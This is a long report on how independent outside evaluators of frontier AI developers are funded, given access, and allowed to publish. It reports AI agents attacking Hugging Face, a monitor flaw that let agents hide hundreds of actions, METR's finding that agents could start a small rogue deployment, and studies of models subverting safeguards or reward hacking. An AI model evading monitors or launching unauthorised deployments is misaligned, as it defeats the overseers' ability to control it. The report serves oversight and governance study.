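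Good evidence shows that people move between these organisations, but not that the moves have changed findings. An evaluator could look for an effect by having the same transcripts graded by two researchers, one of whom has never worked for the developer or applied for a job there. Long waiting periods between jobs would reduce the temptation to favour a developer, but would also shrink the pool of candidates from which METR already struggles to hire.

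METR has been criticized more for its donors than for the shares its staff own. The donors include the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, which also paid for Epoch's set of unsolved mathematics problems. Others, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have close links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and gives great weight to AI risk. According to The Straits Times, some critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. One of these critics is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

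Some of the ties are personal. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, whom Xataka describes as a founder of effective altruism. Xataka adds that the marriage does not mean the Amodei family funds METR.

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe would probably welcome alarming findings, while developers usually prefer reassuring ones. Shared donors are therefore weak evidence that METR is lenient towards developers in general. The critics suspect, more specifically, that METR favours Anthropic over its rivals. Evaluators with different donors could test this by assessing the same models from several companies. If METR were consistently more lenient towards Anthropic's models, that would support the suspicion. So far, the critics have pointed to connections, not a pattern in METR's results.

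Evaluators may also depend on a developer's models to do their own work. METR, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 to help build one of its measurements. METR receives tokens from several developers, so it could switch models if one company withdrew its support. An evaluator that had built its grader around a single developer's model would find switching harder. Experiments show that a model judge can favour text like its own, but they do not show that this bias has distorted any of METR's published assessments.

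### Changing who chooses and who pays

Several proposals would change how evaluators are funded. They differ in who selects the evaluator and in what the developer can still withhold after an unfavourable report.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the developer can still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, as with Faculty | The developer | The developer | Fees, future work and access |
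| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from those the government has licensed | Usually the developer | Fees and future work |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers together | Access, and contributions if these are voluntary |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Access, at the risk of losing its cover |
| Assignment by a neutral body | The neutral body | The developer, a fund or the state | Access, unless the rules require it |
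| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers | Access, unless the law requires it |

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to have developers hire their own checkers. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* records. Other measures create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether developers meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain IVOs. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs. One Californian IVO bill failed, but CNBC reports that the governor has since signed two others.

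Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, told CNBC that government oversight is necessary because evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these frameworks developers would still typically select and pay the IVO. An IVO can lose its licence, but a dissatisfied developer can still switch to a competing IVO.

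The inequality from the economics of auditing shows how much a licence can achieve. Suppose an IVO has n clients whose future work is worth L each, and loses its licence, and with it all n clients, if somebody discovers a false report. If the chance of discovery is q, and an honest but unwelcome report lowers the chance of keeping one client by d, honesty pays when

q × nL > d × L, or d < nq

If an evaluator has five clients and a 5% chance of being caught in a dishonest report, it earns more by reporting honestly only if an unwelcome report lowers its chance of keeping the client by less than 25 percentage points. If regular re-checks raise the chance of being caught to 20%, it earns more by reporting honestly even if the client is almost certain to leave. Since there are few frontier developers, each evaluator will continue to have few clients, and the licence will offer limited protection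 unless somebody re-checks the work.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could provide the first money for the pooled fund they propose by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report attempted interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. These safeguards are essential because developers would still control access.

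The fund would also be small next to current private spending, with each leading company contributing roughly $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture, although that figure probably covers more than assessments. A company with $50 billion in capital spending would have to contribute 0.4% of that spending, eight times the suggested rate, to match Anthropic's figure. Otherwise the fund's assessors could have to compete for staff with much richer evaluators that the developers had chosen. METR would also have to decide whether its refusal of company money extends to money pooled by several companies.

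AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money on claims. If a policy pays out $1 billion in an accident and the true yearly chance of one is 2%, the insurer should expect claims of $20 million a year. If an evaluator favors the developer and puts the chance at 1%, the insurer will charge about $10 million a year, before costs and profit, and lose $10 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has good reason to hire an accurate evaluator. If developers cannot operate without insurance, the insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that does not give the evaluator enough access.

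This incentive weakens for the rarest and largest harms. If an accident causes $100 billion of damage but the policy covers only $1 billion, the insurer gains nothing from preventing the other $99 billion. When accidents are very rare, an insurer can also charge too little for years before it discovers the mistake. Koivula and Tlaie, who favour lower premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments, acknowledge that systemic and global AI risks are harder to insure than the more localised risks of the car industry. They also argue for robust liability law. Without it, victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm, leaving the insurer with little to pay. Insurance is better suited to frequent, measurable losses, such as damage from an agent's break-in, than to the catastrophic risks that METR studies.

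A neutral body could assign evaluators without waiting for an insurance market. Random assignment was part of the reform that made pollution reports in Gujarat much more accurate, but a neutral body for AI would have few qualified evaluators to choose from. Large consulting firms could add evaluators fastest, but they are also the most likely to have other business with developers. Accenture, for example, has about 799,000 employees and can hire far more people than METR. A neutral body would therefore start with few evaluators unless its conflict-of-interest rules were loose enough to admit firms like Accenture.

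Public funding could increase the supply without creating that conflict. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four ways of developing evaluations: by governments themselves, by government contractors, by outside organisations with grants, and by AI companies. A government could use any of the first three, and could give specialised nonprofits contracts long enough to keep them operating through a year of low donations. It could also require developers by law to provide access, which a fund or charity cannot do. Federal action of this kind is unlikely soon in the United States, because President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and, according to CNBC, intends to let companies police themselves.

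## Outside evaluators working with and inside AI companies

The US government leaves AI developers to police themselves, so an outside evaluator works mainly on the terms it can negotiate with them. Those terms changed quickly during 2026. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, METR had six people inside Anthropic and the right to publish without a veto from Anthropic.

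### A report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was an early attempt at better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

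METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

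METR acknowledges that a company could leave the exercise without any public notice until it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four named took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It says that a number of interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

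METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions, including those about the silent exit and how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out such claims is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons probably deprived readers of more useful information, since a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents worst.

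### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day visit to examine the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their conclusions on a less complete record.

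Six days was still very little time for so much material. AI agents helped to read it, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later wrote that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports. These flaws probably affect the conclusions about what OpenAI's agents were trying to do more than they affect the counts of agents and messages, because a program can largely check the counts.

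OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. They also said they were conscious of the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

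Readers of the final report cannot tell how much the investigators softened it. The report still included much that embarrassed OpenAI, and it contradicted the company's account of why the agents had attacked. The investigators' concern about future access may therefore have affected the wording more than the findings, but only comparing the drafts could confirm that.

METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for another exercise at OpenAI that summer, a test of the system that monitors the company's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each nonprofit sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building. They found several vulnerabilities,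 including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has since repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public received a broad summary two months later. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

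### Negotiations over the right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that evaluators should have editorial independence. Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were still privately asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

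The companies feared that evaluators embedded at one company would carry its secrets to another. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at a competitor at the same time. The ban would further limit the already scarce supply of evaluators and make it harder for one person to compare two companies.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. In the summer's monitoring exercise, however, METR and Redwood could not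 disclose the redactions on their own authority.

A developer's right to redact confidential information can have a similar effect to a right to approve the full text if the contract defines "confidential" broadly. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A developer could regard almost anything an evaluator learns inside the company as confidential, including the evidence for an unwelcome finding. How the contract defines "confidential" and who settles disputes over the definition therefore matter as much as whether the developer has a formal veto.

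### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. In a later statement it called the matter a breach of trust, but Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did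 not give more specific reasons.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was dismissed for repeatedly warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as calling the stated reason "pretextual".

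The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its internal investigation, perhaps partly for legal reasons, and the researchers infer its motive from what it told them and from the timing. The three may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked other employees breaking. An outside lawyer acceptable to both sides could examine the internal record without making it public.

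The dismissals may affect outside evaluations even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees know where the problems are, and some may now hesitate to talk to an evaluator because they do not know what their colleagues did wrong. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three dismissed employees said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely. OpenAI could reduce this fear by explaining generally which kinds of disclosure it allows, without discussing the three cases. OpenAI replied publicly that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

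Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters. At the first level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public. At the third, it has access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to those at the second level.

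METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. METR can say that it disagrees with a redaction and describe its nature, as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

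SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. A trial period is a sensible way to find out whether an outside organisation can keep secrets, but it also means that SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to move SecureBio up a level. If Anthropic wrote down the conditions for moving up beforehand and limited them to security and competence, SecureBio would have less reason to fear that an unwelcome finding would count against it.

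Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

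A rough calculation supports Krell's point about numbers. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would take about 153,000 hours, or 14 years for six people who each work 1,800 hours a year. METR's team will therefore have to choose small samples or rely on AI models to do most of the reading, which has the weaknesses that Greenblatt found in the Hugging Face investigation.

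Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot end its own supervision, and its regulator can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can only advise, so its influence depends mostly on what it can publish. It has more freedom to publish than American bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are largely confidential. The public relies on the regulator to act on what those examiners find.

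### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Altman promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to that.

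Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

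The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one of them. This restriction is more serious than an ordinary redaction because a developer's internal models may be more capable than its products, and employees may already rely on them for important work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The agreement limits Apollo to particular claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*,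 OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it cannot withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to additional people. That helps when the evaluator knows whom to ask for, but not when an employee has noticed a problem the evaluator doesn't know about. After the October dismissals, such an employee would have good reason to keep quiet.

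Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages can show what staff knew at the time of an event and which warnings they discussed, and formal interviews months later are a poor substitute for them.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will have access to saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

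Goodfire, the fourth organisation, develops methods for studying what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi writes that this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire later assessed a model whose training run it had helped debug, it would be checking its own work.

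According to thezvi, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. This is an obvious omission after the Hugging Face attack, since staff had received an alarm weeks earlier and let the test continue. OpenAI says embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. It plans a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, with broader access.

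| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can keep from publication | Whether the evaluator can disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information | Any non-public information about the company | Yes; METR did so only if they were highly relevant |
| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | No |
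| Anthropic, first tier | Material for one narrow question | The whole report | Not public |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Redacted passages | Yes, and it can challenge them |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Nearly what a risk assessment employee sees | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Yes, and it can challenge them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |
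| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, internal tests and transcripts | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### METR's assessment of faster research at Anthropic

METR's 5 November report shows how much readers can learn when an evaluator is free to draw its own conclusions but the evidence is secret. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The project was separate from the embedded team and began before Amodei proposed embedding evaluators.

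METR estimated that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, and its best guess was that much of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. METR said it could be overstating the acceleration, which might be confined to well-specified tasks. It found no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would slow progress significantly within 12 months. However, it said its view had changed during the project and it might have missed something.

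METR also compared these data with the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic left METR's conclusions alone but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also could not publish its more detailed estimates. As a result, METR wrote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

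Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

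The safety reason is plausible, because a method that speeds up one laboratory's research would probably help another. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding exactly the same information, so outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to go public later that month. Nobody has shown that this influenced the redactions, and evidence of faster progress might have appealed to investors as much as it worried regulators.

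McCandlish's argument applies less to some kinds of evidence than to others. A list of the techniques that saved Anthropic the most time would help a competitor, but the number of employees METR interviewed, the spread of their estimates or the number of data series behind the main result would reveal much less. Anthropic could have labelled each redaction as made for safety or commercial reasons, so that readers would know how much evidence it was withholding to protect its business.

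### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's critics suspect that its connections make it lenient towards Anthropic. The finding that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration is evidence against this, and METR had criticised Anthropic before.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models since October 2025. For the first review, METR received existing internal material and written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions separately. METR published one review of the February version and another of a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and explained how the two reviews differ, so readers can see which objections Anthropic dealt with after METR raised them.

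The sharpest criticism came in May, when METR said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it.

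METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release. METR's own tests showed that the model could not do research and development in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

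A simple calculation helps to weigh this kind of evidence. For an observer who is unsure whether an evaluator is independent or captured, a published criticism changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(criticism | independent) / P(criticism | captured)

Suppose an independent evaluator would publish criticism this severe in 60% of such cases and a captured one in 20%. The criticism then triples the odds that the evaluator is independent, so an observer who started at 50% should move to 75%. It would be weaker evidence if captured evaluators often criticised a developer's reasoning while accepting its conclusion, since such criticism does the developer little harm. METR did this in its May review. Its November finding is stronger evidence of independence, because METR said that Anthropic's public account understated what was happening, and the question was of great interest to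 regulators.

The November assessment also supports METR's earlier objection that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR found that this had happened. But the assessment does not independently confirm the objection, because METR made both judgements and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for the November one.

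However, METR admits that concern for its relationships with developers affected what it wrote in both the four-company report and the Hugging Face investigation. This candour makes deliberate dishonesty unlikely, but evaluators can report only the pressure they notice, and the research on auditors suggests that much of this influence is unconscious.

### Evidence and verdicts

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra helped lead the Hugging Face investigation for METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It appeared in September, six weeks before Anthropic's redactions made the question urgent.

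An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the figures mean. Cotra says that researchers have no comparable agreement on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove. An evaluator who only confirmed those claims would add little, so Cotra argues that outsiders should act more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and finding ways to test them.

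Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the results in detail. Developers could learn from one another's safety work, which they can rarely share in private because of competition and the law. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. Other researchers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly one unnoticed.

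The third benefit bears most directly on independence. If two evaluators publish only that a risk is low, a reader cannot tell whether they did careful work or did the developer a favour. If they also publish their data and methods, a competent outsider can spot a missing test or an unjustified assumption. Conflict-of-interest rules restrict who may do an assessment, but published evidence can also expose an honest evaluator's mistakes.

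Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited time will prevent complete transparency. The Hugging Face report described its methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code. Cotra still considers it detailed enough for a careful reader to interpret the evidence about as well as its writers can. This may be too optimistic, since the writers had seen transcripts and spoken to staff, while readers depend on the evidence the writers selected.

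There is also a serious case for secrecy. If evaluators publish whatever they see, developers may show them less, and in most places developers can still refuse them access. A detailed account of the gaps in a monitoring system could help attackers exploit those gaps before the developer fixes them. It could also end up in the training data of later models, which might learn from it how to avoid detection. METR and Redwood could reasonably publish less about the flaws they found at OpenAI than they told the company, but these reasons don't explain why they had to keep quiet about redactions.

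Cotra and McCandlish both assume that competitors read these reports closely. Cotra wants them to copy good safety practices, and McCandlish fears that they will copy whatever speeds up research. For many subjects, information about safety practices is easy to separate from information that would speed up research. For example, an evaluator can describe how a company investigates an alarm without explaining how it trains its models. The November assessment was an unusually hard case because the evidence that research had accelerated also showed how to accelerate it.

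When evidence really is too dangerous or valuable to publish, a second group of outsiders could read the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions. Transluce's agreement includes a version of this, although the reader is a committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. A reader with no ties to either side could have examined METR's 100 pages and told the public whether the doubling was well supported. This would provide a check on METR but few of the other benefits Cotra describes, because other developers and most scientists would still lack the evidence.

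## What standards, contracts and laws require of an independent evaluator

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements gave each of four evaluators different rights, because each had negotiated its own terms. A written standard gives an evaluator something to cite when negotiating, and a law can settle some of the terms beforehand. The main voluntary standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system of audits for frontier developers. For comparison, American law has rules for the accountants who audit listed companies, and the EU AI Act has rules for notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale.

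| Clause | AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | US auditors of listed companies | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Developer may cover costs, but payment never depends on results | Never depends on results; at higher levels, somebody else pays | Company pays; fees cannot depend on results | Developer normally pays |
| Equity | Evaluator discloses relevant conflicts | Lead auditors hold no direct shares; others disclose theirs | No direct shares for the firm or the audit staff | Independence from anyone with an economic interest in the system |
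| Other business with the developer | Evaluator discloses relevant conflicts | Strict boundary between audits and consulting | No direct business relationship; no consulting of many kinds | No consultancy |
| Choice of evaluator | No rule | Standard terms to discourage shopping for a lenient auditor | Audit committee of the company's board | Usually the developer |
| Access | Evaluator requests a near-final model and one without safeguards, and discloses shortages | Increases with the level of audit | Auditor can withhold a clean opinion if records are missing | Documents and data, and the model if necessary |
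| Publication | Evaluator's own report, where disclosure is appropriate | Summary or redacted report for the public; full report for the board | Opinion appears with the accounts | Certificate, with no duty to publish test results |
| Redaction disclosure | Evaluator indicates whether redactions materially affect its conclusions | Report lists exclusions and reasons | Client cannot edit the opinion | No rule |
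| Retaliation | No rule | Protected channels for staff; conditional legal protection for auditors | Protection for staff who report fraud; disclosure of disputes with a departing auditor | EU whistleblower law |
| Separation of test systems | Private held-out tasks; developers do not get the answers | Developer cannot observe or influence tests | Not applicable | No rule on isolating an agent |

### Standards written by evaluators

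AEF-1 sets what it calls minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The standard also lets the evaluator decide what to measure and what counts as success.

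Evaluators adopt AEF-1, but developers don't have to. When OpenAI gave SecureBio four days with its Astra model instead of the agreed five, SecureBio could not use its principles to make OpenAI extend the test. Those principles only require SecureBio to tell the public if it considers its access inadequate. Such a disclosure is still useful because readers can then discount a reassuring result.

SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information. It says developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". This rule addresses the most obvious abuse, but a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, and SecureBio's principles don't name an outside arbiter for disputes over such findings.

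SecureBio applies these principles to every model assessment. It is currently reviewing one chapter of a risk report at Anthropic, and Anthropic has to approve publication. If such a review doesn't count as a model assessment, an evaluator can follow its own rules and still let the developer veto publication.

SecureBio has added several rules of its own to AEF-1. It regularly compares a model's results on held-out tasks and on tasks that others have seen, and it gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't train for particular questions. Firms may not train on any part of its tests. Testing a hosted model exposes even the held-out tasks to the developer, so the comparison becomes less informative with repeated use.

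The Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators, from the evaluators' open letter of September 2026, forbid significant business ties that AEF-1 only requires evaluators to disclose. They also ask for full editorial control, which Apollo Research and Transluce did not obtain from OpenAI two months later.

Canadian government guidance, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and share enough detail for others to judge the evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. Evaluators can follow this advice only if their contracts with developers allow it.

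### Guidance written by developers

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators is mostly about measurement. OpenAI asks them to state what claim a test supports, which harness and budget they used, and how they checked for cheating, contamination, refusals and broken tasks. The playbook cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which a tenfold increase in the model's token budget improved performance by up to 59%, so a report that omits the budget can be badly misleading.

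The playbook has no rules on payment, conflicts of interest or redaction, so an evaluator that OpenAI owned outright could follow all of it. Its technical advice is good, though, and OpenAI would have benefited from following it more closely. In May 2026 the playbook warned evaluators about tasks that nobody can solve, two months before OpenAI ran ExploitGym with many such tasks.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes members' practices but does not prescribe any. It lists "independence of judgment" among the features of a good assessment and sets no conditions for it. It also allows employees to carry out some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the company's tests.

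The Frontier Model Forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, while AEF-1 calls for sufficient access. These can amount to the same access when the developer and evaluator agree on what a test requires. When they disagree, the developer decides under the Forum's approach, and an evaluator who suspects a problem outside the agreed scope may be unable to show that it needs to look there.

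### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how much confidence it justifies, on their scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They are especially concerned about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges a whole company by one part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the coding agent on sale has good safeguards but miss an internal version with wider permissions and fewer controls.

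| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Answers and reasoning from several model versions; a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
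| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and unannounced inspections as well | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are rough estimates. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, less than even the few weeks typical of AAL-1. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including internal data and interviews, but it examined one question rather than the whole company.

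The rules on independence become stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts. AAL-2 adds accreditation, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and income from more than one source. The company may still pay the auditor at these two levels, but from AAL-3 up somebody else must. At AAL-4, several teams chosen independently of one another check the company.

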